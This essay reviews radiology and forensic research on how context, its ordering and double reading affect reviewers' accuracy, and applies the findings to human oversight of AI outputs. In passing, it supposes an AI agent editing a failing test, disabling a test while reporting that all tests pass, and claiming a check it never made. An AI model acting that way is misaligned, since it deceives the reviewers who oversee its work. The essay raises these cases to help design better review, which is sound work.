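However, interstitial disease can be hard to see, so obvious signs may not fully explain Cooperstein's result. Castillo and colleagues point out that the histories in that experiment followed general criteria suited to any examination. Rickett's readers, by contrast, knew which part of the hand to look at.

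Weak images are another case where the history might help. In the first hours after a stroke, a plain CT scan often shows little, while a type of MRI called diffusion-weighted imaging shows most strokes clearly. Mullins, Lev and colleagues (2002), in *Influence of availability of clinical history on detection of early stroke*, compared radiologists' reports with patients' diagnoses at discharge. If the request form mentioned a suspected stroke, the sensitivity of CT was 52%, compared with 38% if it did not, and specificity was 95% rather than 89%. With MRI, sensitivity was 95% and 94%. (Castillo and colleagues list MRI specificity as having improved, but it was 94% with the mention of stroke and 98% without.)

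However, Mullins and colleagues sorted patients by what was already on the form instead of choosing which scans came with a history. A doctor is more likely to write "stroke?" about someone who can't move an arm than about someone who is dizzy. If the more obvious strokes were also larger, they would have been easier to see on CT whatever the doctor had written. The MRI result doesn't rule this out, because MRI picked up nearly all the strokes anyway.

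*Effect of Clinical History on Interpretation of Computed Tomography for Acute Stroke* (Hung, Finn and colleagues, 2019) reports a fairer test, which found almost no effect. Three radiologists read CT scans from 100 patients with minor or passing strokes. They read the scans both with and without a detailed history, in random order and four weeks apart. They were right 49% of the time with the history and 47% without it. Minor strokes may leave nothing visible on CT, in which case no history could help. The radiologists probably also knew they were looking for strokes, even without the history.

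Von Kummer and colleagues (1996), another team in Castillo's review, had already mentioned stroke to their six readers. Also knowing which side of the patient's body was weak made no significant difference. If the gain that Mullins and colleagues found was real, most of it may have come from the word "stroke" alone, and further details may add little.

The history should also matter more when there are many things to look for. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022) asked three radiologists in Dresden to search CT scans of the chest and abdomen for a tumour. The 84 patients had one of seven kinds of cancer or none. The history came from the real request, with any suspected diagnosis removed. With the history, accuracy in finding the main tumour rose from 77% to 87%, and specificity stayed above 90%. The share of lung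 cancers found rose from 63% to 89%. The share of liver cancers found fell from 74% to 70%, a difference that could easily be chance.

The least experienced reader, a trainee with only one year of training, improved the most when given the clinical history. The trainee's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, about the same as that of a colleague with 15 years' experience who read without the history (85%). But the reading with the history always came second, at least three months after the first, so the trainee's extra training may explain some of the improvement.

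The same information can also affect readers differently. In *Diagnostic performance of chest radiography for pediatric tuberculosis*, three experts reread X-rays of 75 children after receiving limited clinical information. Their combined sensitivity rose from 38.9% to 50.0%, and their specificity from 87.9% to 97.0%. Two found many more cases of tuberculosis, while the third, who had raised the most false alarms at first, improved mainly by raising fewer.

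A clinical history can't help a reviewer if it fits all the possible diagnoses equally well. Benign and malignant tumours of the uterine muscle, for example, often cause similar symptoms. In *Machine Learning Applied to Pre-Operative Computed-Tomography-Based Radiomic Features*, three radiologists tried to tell them apart on CT. Their AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.78 from the scans alone, and adding clinical data did not significantly improve them.

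Knowing the clinical history can bring a modest benefit on a mixed set of ordinary X-rays. *Radiology reporting*, which warns against overestimating the effect, describes a 1997 experiment by Tudor in which the average accuracy of five experienced radiologists rose from 77% to 80% when they knew the history.

### Why the same finding can mean different things

The evidence about a patient includes both the reader's finding and the pretest probability, which is how likely the problem was before anyone looked at the scan. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining the two. Health Imaging reports that Yapp and colleagues think pretest probability is a likely reason readers do better with the history.

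Suppose the reader from the earlier example of 100 scans, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, reviews scans from two groups of 1,000 patients. The problem is present in 2% of the first group and 30% of the second, whose histories point towards it.

| | 2% have the problem | 30% have the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the problem | 20 | 300 |
| Real problems reported | 16 | 240 |
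| False alarms | 98 | 70 |
| Reported problems that are real | 16 of 114 (14%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| Problems among patients passed as clear | 4 of 886 (0.5%) | 60 of 690 (8.7%) |

Even though the reader is equally skilled in both groups, a reported problem is probably real in the high-risk group and probably a false alarm in the low-risk group. A clear result is also less reliable in the high-risk group, where about one in 11 patients passed as clear has the problem. A reader who knows a patient's group can dismiss a faint shadow if the patient is low-risk and ask for another scan if the patient is high-risk.

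Bayes' rule also explains why the history matters more with weak images. The odds that a reported problem is real equal the odds before the scan multiplied by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity). For the reader in the table, that ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8.

For patients whose forms did not mention stroke, the multiplier is about 3.5 for CT (0.38 / 0.11) and 47 for MRI (0.94 / 0.02). Suppose one patient has a 10% chance of a stroke before the scan and another has a 30% chance. If a radiologist reports a stroke on CT, the probabilities become 28% and 60%, so the chance before the scan still matters a great deal. After a positive MRI, they become 84% and 95%, and the doctor will probably treat both patients for stroke.

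A history can also change what the reader sees. If the request lists pain at the base of the thumb, the reader will spend longer on that joint and may notice a crack they would have missed. Bayes' rule with a fixed sensitivity leaves out this improvement in sensitivity. Both effects depend on the history being right, and a wrong one can lead the reader to the wrong joint.

The same reasoning applies to AI work. Suppose an AI agent has edited a software test. The edit is probably harmless if the user asked for the tests to be updated, but a reviewer should look much more closely at an identical edit if the agent had spent the previous hour failing that test.

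### The question asked

A radiology report can be accurate and still leave out what the doctor needed to know. Cohen and Ellett (2012), in *Quality of Communication*, studied reports on X-rays taken to check that a feeding tube just passed through the patient's nose had its tip in the stomach. Radiologists stated the tip's position in the report's concluding summary in 134 of 141 cases (95%) when the request gave "tube placement" as the reason for the X-ray, but in 4 of 13 (31%) when the request did not mention the tube.

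The smaller group had only 13 cases, so the true figure could be from about 10% to 60%. Some radiologists may also have given the position elsewhere in the report. Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Aubin and colleagues (2010) found an even larger difference in an experiment that Castillo and colleagues include. Six specialists read 79 MRI scans of the neck. In about half of the patients, the vertebral arteries, which a surgeon could accidentally injure, followed an unusual course. When the request gave only the patient's symptoms, the specialists never mentioned these arteries. When the request included a question about them, all six described them every time. Three of the specialists then identified all 39 abnormal cases, and the other three missed one each, so the earlier omissions were not due to a lack of skill or to the images.

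But the second request also defined what counted as an abnormal artery, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the definition. This may not matter much to someone who writes instructions for reviewers, since a good question often needs a definition.

Omissions like these are common in ordinary practice. Henry, Paziuk and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Atlantoaxial Level Overlooked in the Radiologic Interpretation*, reviewed the MRI reports of 219 patients who had neck surgery. In 187 of the reports (85.4%), the radiologist did not mention the joint between the top two bones of the spine. Henry and colleagues then reviewed the scans themselves and found an abnormality in that joint in 18 patients. The original radiologists had not reported it in 13 of them.

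A surgeon who read one of those 187 reports could not tell whether the radiologist had checked the joint and found it normal or had never looked at it. Someone reviewing an AI's summary of a lease has the same problem, and won't notice that the summary omits the break clause unless they know what the tenant asked. Reading more carefully won't help, because nothing in the summary is wrong. The user's request should therefore be the first context a reviewer gets, preferably in the user's own words.

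### A large randomised experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, which they revised in August 2026, tested the value of the history on a much larger group of readers. They had 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through teleradiology companies, read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients at Stanford. They randomised which readings came with the clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. (They also randomised access to an AI's predictions.)

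The radiologists gave a probability for each of two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in the heart and the middle of the chest. Under the reference standard, an abnormality counted as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. A radiologist's error was the distance from that standard, so someone who said 30% when the standard was "present" was off by 0.7. Without the history or AI help, the average error was 0.226. The history reduced it by 0.009, or 4.0%.

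The 4.0% cut in average distance is statistically significant but very small, less than one percentage point of probability per judgement. It looks so small beside the older results partly because it is not comparable with their measure, an eight-point rise in the share of correct diagnoses. The cases also differ. A history can do little to improve the reading of a plainly normal X-ray, and only about 15% of the judgements in the Stanford cases concerned an abnormality that the panel considered present. Rickett and colleagues deliberately chose subtle fractures for 30 of their 50 sets.

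The histories were also real, and some doctors' notes contained only the main symptom or no clinical information. Loy and Irwig had already found smaller effects with real histories. Random ordering removed the practice effect that could have inflated results like Song's. None of the patients had earlier X-rays, so the experiment can't show what an earlier scan would have added, although that may be the most useful context for a case like Schaffer's nodule.

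A more serious problem is that the panel saw the history too. If the notes mention fever and a cough, both the panel and a reader who has seen the notes will lean towards a lung infection, so they will agree more often whether or not the patient has one. *The Effect of Clinical Knowledge on the Evaluation of Sacroiliac Joint Radiography* gives an example from X-rays of the joints at the base of the spine. Agreement between readers for the right-hand joint rose from 0.53 to 0.77, on the same scale as before, once they had the clinical information, but by then they all knew that the patient had been diagnosed with the disease.

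In the appendix to their paper, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment as the standard. When those radiologists had seen the clinical history, seeing it brought readers 0.014 closer to the standard. When they had not, seeing it left readers 0.003 further away, a difference well within chance. The benefit also became too small to distinguish from zero when the researchers kept only the cases where the panel's view was clear, and there was no clear gain in judging whether a patient was normal overall.

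A standard set by people without the history is also biased, because it can count the correct use of a relevant fact as a mistake. So the experiment shows that the history brings readers slightly closer to experts who know it, but not whether it makes them more accurate. Schön and colleagues had only three readers, but they checked the readings against tissue samples and follow-up scans, which is better evidence of accuracy. A company testing whether context helps people review its AI code should likewise count the changes that later caused a failure, rather than ask a panel that has read the same notes.

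### The firm that found no benefit

Anjali Agrawal was surprised to find that fuller clinical histories were not associated with fewer errors at Teleradiology Solutions. Her team reviewed more than 800 cases that clients had referred for a quality check. They wanted figures that would persuade client hospitals to write better requests, according to Ridley in *Inadequate history may not affect emergency radiology reads*. Detailed histories were much more common in the cases with errors than in those without, and inadequate histories were not associated with worse errors.

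The team, too, attributes this to doctors writing more about difficult patients, which could hide a large benefit. Suppose half of 2,000 cases are hard, and doctors write a detailed history for 80% of the hard cases but only 20% of the easy ones.

| | Short history | Detailed history |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 16 errors in 800 (2%) | 2 errors in 200 (1%) |
| Hard cases | 20 errors in 200 (10%) | 48 errors in 800 (6%) |
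| All cases | 36 errors in 1,000 (3.6%) | 50 errors in 1,000 (5%) |

In this example, a detailed history halves the error rate in easy cases and cuts it by 40% in hard ones, but the overall error rate is still higher for cases with detailed histories. A software company would be misled in the same way if it compared code reviews that had long briefings with those that had short ones, because people write long briefings for difficult changes.

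Agrawal also concluded that experienced radiologists may not need much clinical information in emergencies. Imaging Technology News attributes this to the fairly well-defined mix of cases in emergency work, and says the result might not hold for trainees. Agrawal's conclusion is plausible, and the small effect among Agarwal and colleagues' teleradiologists fits it. But Agrawal's figures can't distinguish experts who don't need the history from experts whose benefit is hidden by the difficulty of their cases.

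### Where the missing history can come from

Doctors often have useful information that they leave out of a request. Lacson and colleagues (2018), whose study Castillo and colleagues also cover, compared 315 requests for scans of the lower back or abdomen with the doctors' own notes. In 135 cases (43%), the request was incomplete or contradicted the notes in a way that could have affected the reading.

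The patient can fill some of these gaps. Doshi and colleagues (2017) gave two radiologists questionnaires in which patients with abdominal pain had described their symptoms, past operations and where it hurt. With the questionnaires, one radiologist identified the cause of the pain in seven more of 100 cases, and the other in four more. In a 2019 study by Maizlin and Somers, the staff who took the images added notes. Radiologists rated the notes important in 173 of 250 cases, but nobody checked whether the notes made their reports more accurate.

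A hospital can also specify what a request must contain. Qureishi and colleagues (2014) studied requests for CT scans of the bone around the ear before and after their department introduced a guideline for writing them. The share of reports that gave a diagnosis or ruled out an important complication rose from 52% to 94%. The guideline was specific to that kind of scan, unlike the general criteria in Cooperstein's experiment. Similarly, a form for reviewing AI-written code might ask which systems depend on the change, a question that a form for reviewing customer emails would not need.

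Reading a history takes a radiologist little time. Cooperstein's readers needed about 6.5 seconds more per case, and those in Agarwal and colleagues' study needed about 8 seconds more on top of roughly two and a half minutes. These figures exclude the time someone spends finding the information and writing it down. They also come from short requests and a page of test results, but the full record of an AI agent's work can run to hundreds of pages. Somebody would have to decide what to show the reviewer.

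## When context misleads, and when to show it

A fact that helps a reviewer find a real problem can also make them see one that isn't there. In a 1981 experiment by Doubilet and Herman, which Castillo and colleagues include in their review, radiologists read seven chest X-rays containing eight abnormalities. They found 38% of the abnormalities when the patient's history was unrelated, and 84% when it hinted at the right answer. They also reported nine abnormalities that did not exist, all suggested by the history.

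Seven films are too few for precise figures. Detection rose much more than in most of the experiments above, probably because these histories pointed directly to the abnormality.

### Suggestive and mistaken histories

In *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) asked four radiologists to look for signs of bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, on 50 X-rays. Each X-ray came with a history describing either bronchiolitis or a well child. The history was correct for all the clear-cut X-rays but wrong for half of the borderline ones.

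A history of bronchiolitis made the radiologists report more signs of the disease on borderline normal films, but it made no significant difference on borderline films from the bronchiolitis group. According to Castillo and colleagues, the history increased false alarms and slightly reduced overall performance.

These radiologists listed extra signs when they had the history, and Babcook and colleagues concluded that the history had changed how the radiologists interpreted the image itself. If it had only made them more willing to diagnose bronchiolitis, they could have listed the same signs as before and drawn a different conclusion. If Babcook and colleagues are right, a reviewer can't fix the problem afterwards by discounting the history, because it has already affected the evidence the reviewer thinks they saw.

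Real requests are sometimes wrong too. In a study by Leslie and colleagues (2000), also in Castillo's review, two of three radiologists reported each of 50 CT scans, at first knowing only the patient's name, age and sex. After seeing the request, they changed 19 of the 100 reports. (Castillo and colleagues' text gives 38%, apparently because it divides by the 50 scans.) Ten reports became more accurate, but in three of five cases where the request was wrong, the report became less accurate.

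Zhianpour and Janghorbani (*Effect of Clinical Information on Brain CT Scan Interpretation*, 2003) tested how true and false clinical histories affect diagnosis. Three radiologists in Iran read 100 brain scans in three rounds, at least a month apart. They had no history in the first round, the true history in the second and an invented one in the third. Compared with the first round, they changed their diagnosis in 87 of 300 readings (29%) with the true history and in 72 (24%) with the false one.

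The paper also reports 180 correct diagnoses without a history, 267 with the true one and 108 with the false one. These numbers are inconsistent. The radiologists gave the same diagnosis in all three rounds in exactly 180 readings, and each radiologist's count of these readings equals their count of correct first-round diagnoses. If they are the same readings, at least 180 diagnoses were correct with the false history, not the 108 reported.

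Some of the changes would have happened without any history, because radiologists often read the same image differently the second time. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1959 study of chest X-rays in which the rate of disagreement between a radiologist's own readings was 21%. The rate for brain CT may differ, but the false histories could be responsible for much less than the 24% suggests.

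Requests are more often incomplete than false. McCorkle reports in *Importance of Clinical Health Information at the Point of Radiology Order* that 81% of the requests in Lacson's study were incomplete in some way.

Information can also change on its way to the radiologist. *Project to Improve the Transcription of Clinical Order Information* describes a hospital audit of orders that staff had copied into the radiology computer system. In 40% of the sampled records, the reason for the scan did not match the doctor's original order. Paraphrasing a user's request for a reviewer can introduce the same kind of error.

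### Whether the history should come first

If a history can mislead, it might be safer to look at the images first and read the history afterwards. Berbaum and colleagues tested this in 1994, in another experiment that Castillo and colleagues describe. Nine readers looked at 64 X-rays of children's chests and abdomens three times, months apart. They got the history before the X-ray, after it, or not at all.

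| When readers got the history | AUC |
|---|---|
| Before viewing | 0.745 |
| After viewing | 0.693 |
| Never | 0.675 |

The history raised the AUC by 0.070 when readers saw it first, but by only 0.018, about a quarter as much, when they saw it afterwards. The smaller gain was not statistically significant. This is probably because the history helps readers decide where to look, and those who saw it afterwards had already finished looking.

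This is one fairly small experiment, and it measured how well readers detected abnormalities. A late fact can still change what a finding means. If the Saturday radiologist in Schaffer's example had noticed the nodule, hearing about the clean spring scan an hour later would have been just as useful as hearing about it at the start. If the radiologist had missed the nodule, the news would have helped only if it prompted another look at the images. In Leslie's experiment, radiologists improved some reports after seeing the request.

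Some radiologists still recommend looking at the images first. They worry mainly about framing bias, the tendency to let the wording of a question shape the answer. In Brady's example, a CT request for a young patient with a lump includes the note "probable Crohn's disease", an inflammation of the bowel. The radiologist may then attribute a mass to Crohn's and not consider cancer. Sorantin and colleagues advise reviewing the images before reading the referring diagnosis, considering alternatives, and then checking the findings against the diagnosis.

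*Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes*, a study of bone abnormalities, similarly suggests that radiologists assess the new scan alone before opening earlier ones. They could then note any conflict in the report.

These recommendations are plausible, but they are not based on experiments like Berbaum's, which compared the two orders. Readers can also make mistakes by ignoring earlier scans and reports. Sorantin and colleagues reproduce an analysis of 656 delayed diagnoses in which two radiologists blamed over-reliance on an earlier report in 12% of cases and failure to check earlier scans or reports in 11%.

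### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have developed the idea of looking first in more detail. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure for DNA samples that are hard to interpret, such as a mixture from several people. An analyst who already knows the suspect's DNA profile may read an ambiguous mark as a match. Under their procedure, the analyst works in this order:

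1. Interpret the sample from the crime scene and write down which genetic markers would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
2. See the profiles of people whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and update the written interpretation.
3. Calculate how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population.
4. See the suspect's profile and compare it with what is already on paper.

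The analyst may still revise the first interpretation if they document the change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, because a documented change can still be biased. In their version, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner also records their confidence before seeing the reference material. Revising a tentative judgement is then easy to justify, while revising a confident one might require a blind review by a second examiner. They also suggest limiting the number of changes, or letting examiners add to their first analysis but not delete from it.

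Critics questioned whether there was a problem to solve. Jeffrey Wells, a biologist, replied to Krane and colleagues that nobody knew how common this bias was in DNA work, so nobody could tell whether the procedure helped. Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, pointed out that several of the studies they cited tested only students, and that one study of 180 mental health experts found no significant bias.

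One of these studies was a 1984 experiment with forged cheques. Krane and colleagues replied that the students in it were trained examiners, and that four had already qualified as experts in court. Of the six examiners who read suggestive case information, four wrongly concluded that the suspect had written the signatures. All six who didn't see that information answered correctly. But the first group compared the cheques with handwriting from only one suspect, while the second group had samples from three. Having only one suspect may have encouraged examiners to find a match, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference came from the case information.

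They also argued that labs should not wait for better evidence, because sequential unmasking has almost no drawbacks. That may be true for DNA, where the suspect's profile should not influence how an analyst reads the crime-scene sample. But if Berbaum's result holds, it isn't true for X-rays, because the patient's history helps the reader find abnormalities.

A more recent experiment raises doubts about whether the order of information protects people at all. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most of whom had never assessed criminal risk, to score a fictional sex offender on a standard risk scale. All learned the correct result, a below-average risk of reoffending, and then said how closely their own final assessment would follow it.

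One group saw only the facts the scale required. The others also saw irrelevant facts, either before or after scoring. These made people deviate further from the scale, and delaying them did not help. The data were about six times as likely if the delay had no benefit as if it had one.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that sequential unmasking would leave out irrelevant facts, and that real assessors aren't told the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere defend the design in their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), but agree that researchers still need to test experts and other parts of the method, such as documenting changes.

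The participants made their final assessment after seeing everything, so the irrelevant facts could still influence it. The score they gave before seeing those facts stayed on record, but the final assessment could override it. Likewise, a reviewer's first judgement of an AI output protects against bias only if someone keeps it and compares it with the final one.

### Choosing a procedure

The main options for reviewing AI outputs are to show the context first, show the output first, or give two reviewers different context.

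| Procedure | Errors it guards against | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Context first, then the output | Overlooked problems and missing content | Findings that the context suggested, and problems it explained away |
| Output first with a written judgement, then context | Bias from the context in the first judgement | Faint problems, unless the reviewer looks again |
| One reviewer with context and one without | Some of both, if someone compares their findings | Errors that need a file neither reviewer has |

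Reviewers should see the context first when the likely error is an omission, such as a summary of a tenant's lease that leaves out the break clause. A reviewer who wrote a judgement before learning what the tenant wanted would probably call the summary accurate.

Looking at the output first makes more sense when the context contains someone else's conclusion. Berbaum's result suggests that the reviewer should then re-examine the output with the context in hand, rather than change the verdict from memory. The rule that reviewers can add concerns but not delete them would be too strict here, because context can legitimately resolve a concern. If an agent edited a software test at the user's request, the reviewer should be able to withdraw the concern, but should have to write down which fact settled it.

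The two-reviewer option has a precedent in forensic science. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes a conflict between contextual bias, where examiners know too much about the case, and contextual ignorance, where they know so little that they answer the wrong question. One solution is a case manager who knows the whole investigation, decides which tests to run and gives the analyst only the facts they need. For example, the case manager might tell a fingerprint analyst what surface the print came from, but not that the suspect has confessed.

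A case manager for AI work could read the user's full conversation and tell a code reviewer which systems depend on a change, without mentioning that a senior engineer already likes it. This takes a second person's time, and the reviewer will miss any problem that depends on a fact the manager wrongly left out. In the Thompson model, analysts also report back to the manager, who interprets the result using everything known about the case. Without that step, the reviewer could approve well-written code that doesn't do what the user needs.

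An easier compromise is to divide the context. The reviewer would get the question and the plain facts at the start, and other people's conclusions only after making a first judgement. In Brady's example, the radiologist would know the patient's age and that there was a lump before opening the scan, but would read "probable Crohn's disease" afterwards. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a similar principle in a later version of sequential unmasking, which starts with the evidence and then orders other information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is.

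Some evidence from radiology supports this. The history that helped Schön's readers find tumours left out the suspected diagnosis, and Rickett's readers knew the site of an injury, and so where to look, but not what they would find. But neither experiment compared a full request with a stripped-down one. Withholding a suspected diagnosis probably also makes some lesions easier to miss, since a tentative diagnosis helped Berbaum's readers find complex chest lesions in 1988.

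### Context written by the AI under review

When someone checks an AI's work, the most convenient context is often the AI's own account of what the user wanted and what the AI did. An agent can reduce hundreds of pages of records to ten lines. Radiology may move in a similar direction. McCorkle, who works for a malpractice insurer, suggests that hospitals look into software, including AI, that extracts the patient's history from the medical record.

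Any summary can leave out facts or include false ones. An agent might report that all the tests pass and omit that it switched one off, or say that it checked a customer contract it never opened. The invented check is easier to catch because a reviewer can search the agent's log for the contract, while an omission gives the reviewer nothing to search for.

A system's summary of its own work can also repeat the misunderstanding that spoiled the work. Suppose a chatbot misreads the tenant's question as being about how much notice she must give. It answers that question correctly and summarizes her request as a question about notice periods. A reviewer who relies on the summary will find a correct answer to the stated question and miss an error that would be obvious from the tenant's own words.

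Summaries that are usually accurate can still make review worse if the false ones mostly accompany outputs with errors. In an invented example, reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 contain an error, and catch half of the errors without summaries. An accurate summary raises the catch rate to 60%, and a false one lowers it to 20%. If 50 of the 1,000 summaries are false, and 40 of those accompany outputs with errors, reviewers catch 44 errors with summaries, compared with 50 without them.

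| Outputs with an error | Number | Catch rate | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| False summary | 40 | 20% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 44% | 44 |

The reviewers now catch 44 errors instead of 50, even though 95% of the summaries are accurate. With these catch rates, the summaries do harm if more than a quarter of the outputs with errors have a false summary. A company should therefore measure how often summaries are false among outputs known to contain errors, rather than among all outputs, where the rate can be low even when the summaries do harm.

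People may also give too much weight to a system's account even when it is unrelated to the truth. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an experiment in which people judged whether faces matched. The researchers gave them random similarity scores, attributed to the technology, and random background facts about the people pictured, and both misled them. Matching faces is very different from reviewing code, but a line such as "all requirements met" could influence a reviewer much as a high score would.

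The safest starting context is material that the agent did not write, such as the user's original request, the list of changed files and the test results as the testing software recorded them. The agent's summary can help the reviewer navigate a long log, but the reviewer should see it only after making a first judgement, and it should be labelled as the agent's. The reviewer can then check its main claims against the log. If the agent wrote that every test passed but the log shows that one never ran, the reviewer has found a problem that may not be visible in the code.

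## How to combine two reviewers' judgements

When two people review the same output, someone has to turn their judgements into one decision. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) describes the arrangements radiologists use. Suppose reader A notices the nodule in Schaffer's example and reader B, working alone, would miss it.

- Open second read. B looks at the scan with A's report on the screen, then signs or changes it. B will probably check the nodule because the report mentions it. If A had missed it, B would start from a report that calls the lung clear.
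- Independent second read, with either reader able to raise a finding. A and B write separate reports, and the patient gets a follow-up scan because A's report mentions a nodule.
- Joint reading. A and B look at the images together and agree on one report. In a variant, they first read alone and then discuss only the cases on which they differ.
- Arbitration. A and B read separately, and reader C, who knows that they disagree about the nodule, looks at it and decides.
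- Blind third vote. C reads the whole scan without knowing what A and B disagreed about. The nodule stays in the report only if C finds it too. Geijer and Geijer call this "pseudo-arbitration".

### The arithmetic of a second reader

The reader in the earlier examples had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Suppose several readers like this check 1,000 AI outputs, 20 of which contain an error, and either flag or pass each one. Suppose also that their mistakes are unrelated, so one reader is no more likely to miss an error because another missed it.

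If either reader can raise a finding, an error gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so the pair's sensitivity is 96%. But a sound output passes only if both readers pass it, so specificity falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Requiring both readers to agree before a finding counts lowers sensitivity to 64% and raises specificity to 99%. Adding a blind third vote amounts to a majority decision among three readers, with a sensitivity of about 90% and a specificity of about 97%.

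| Rule | Errors caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 16 | 98 | 1,000 |
| Either of two can raise a finding | 19 | 186 | 2,000 |
| Both of two must agree | 13 | 10 | 2,000 |
| Blind third vote on disagreements | 18 | 27 | 2,183 |
| Arbitration by someone who is always right | 19 | 10 | 2,183 |

The last row is an upper limit, because it assumes an arbiter who makes no mistakes. Even a perfect arbiter would never see an error that both readers had passed. Arbitration is also tedious, since only about six of the 183 disputed outputs contain an error.

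### The blind third vote

In 1978, Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists each read 100 chest films alone, then compared several rules for combining their readings. According to Geijer and Geijer, the blind third vote was the most effective method overall. It cut errors by 37%, increased correct interpretations by 18% and added 19% to the cost of each error-free interpretation.

Geijer and Geijer do not give the baseline for these percentages, but it was probably a single reader. If every reading was either right or wrong, each error removed added one correct reading. So 37% of the original errors equals 18% of the original correct readings, which implies about 33 errors per 100 readings with one reader and 21 with the third vote.

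On that baseline, the 19% can't refer to the radiologists' time alone. A third vote needs at least two readings per film, so reading time per correct result would rise from 1/0.67 to at least 2/0.79, or by about 70%. The 19% makes sense if it includes the cost of taking the X-ray, which is the same however many people read it. An AI output may cost very little to produce compared with an hour of an engineer's time, so a company that copied this design should expect its cost per correct result to rise by at least 70%.

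### How much real readers' mistakes overlap

A second reader who hasn't seen the first report can still make the same mistakes as the first reader. We can test this by comparing the results of real pairs of readers with the results we would expect if their mistakes were unrelated.

Warren, Pointon and colleagues (2005), in *Reading protocol for dynamic contrast-enhanced MR images of the breast*, had 44 radiologists read 1,541 breast scans, two to a scan. They took the more suspicious of the two readings, which is the same as letting either reader raise a finding. Sensitivity was 91% and specificity 81%. Single readings had a sensitivity seven points lower and a specificity seven points higher, so 84% and 88%. (Geijer and Geijer list the single readers' sensitivity as 80%.)

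*Detection of lung cancer on the chest radiograph* (Quekel, 2001) used a harder task. Fourteen readers looked at 100 chest films, 30 of them from patients with early lung cancer. Geijer and Geijer report that independent pairs had higher sensitivity than single readers (46% versus 33%) but lower specificity (87% versus 92%).

In *Double-contrast barium enema studies* (Markus, Somers and colleagues, 1990), three radiologists independently read bowel X-rays from 60 patients, which contained 46 visible lesions. One reader found 70.2% of the lesions on average, two together found 83.3% and three together found 89.0%.

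| | Sensitivity, one reader | Two readers, if mistakes were unrelated | Two readers, measured | Share of one reader's misses that the other also missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren, breast MRI | 84% | 97% | 91% | 56% |
| Quekel, chest films | 33% | 55% | 46% | 81% |
| Markus, bowel X-rays | 70% | 91% | 83% | 56% |

The last column is the pair's miss rate divided by the single reader's, for example 9% divided by 16% for Warren. In breast MRI, the second reader missed more than half of the cancers that the first had missed. If their mistakes were unrelated, the second reader would have missed only 16% of them, the same as for any other cancer. The figure is imprecise because the pair's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 83% to 96%, but even the top of that range is below the 97% predicted for unrelated mistakes.

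Readers also share false alarms. If their errors were independent, Warren's pairs would have had a specificity of 77% and Quekel's 85%, but the actual figures were 81% and 87%. So a second reader finds fewer extra problems than independence would predict, but also raises fewer extra false alarms.

The most likely reason for the overlap is that some problems are hard for everyone. *The limited detection of lung cancer on chest X-rays* (Quekel, Goei and colleagues, 2003) reports that radiologists in everyday practice initially missed one in five lung cancers that were visible in hindsight. In 71% of the patients whose cancers were missed, another structure in the chest partly hid the tumour. A second radiologist looking at the same X-ray would face the same obstruction. In nearly half of the missed cases, radiologists missed the cancer at least twice, on successive X-rays.

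Each further reader therefore adds less. In the bowel X-rays, the third reader missed about two-thirds of the lesions that the first two had missed. Each extra find also comes with more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018), the first reader of 99,013 mammograms found 616 cancers and raised 2,312 false alarms, about four per cancer. An independent second reader added 82 cancers and 530 false alarms, more than six per cancer.

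### Whether the second reader should see the first report

Pow, Mello-Thoms and Brennan (2016), in *Evaluation of the effect of double reporting on test accuracy*, write that radiologists generally regard independent reading as the most effective form of double reading. The largest direct comparison, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), supports this only weakly. It covered the mammograms of 1,119,191 women in England. For about a third of the women, the screening software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader. An arbiter or a group settled disagreements.

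When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for tests after her first screening, the second reader agreed 69.8% of the time without seeing that decision and 74.7% of the time when able to see it. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second reader wanted a recall in 2.3% of cases, whether or not they could see the first reader's decision. So second readers seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions to clear. This may be because first readers clear about 95% of mammograms, so the second reader learns very little from seeing that one was cleared.

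A second reader who copies the first reader's false alarm does harm because the two seem to agree, so the case may never reach the arbiter. Sensitivity was almost identical with independent reads (82.4%) and open reads (82.6%). Specificity was 96.9% with independent reads and 96.7% with open reads, so open reading was associated with about two more needless recalls per 1,000 women without cancer. Even this small difference may not come from copying. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader would not see their decision, and first readers had no earlier decision to copy. Some screening centres may simply have had better readers.

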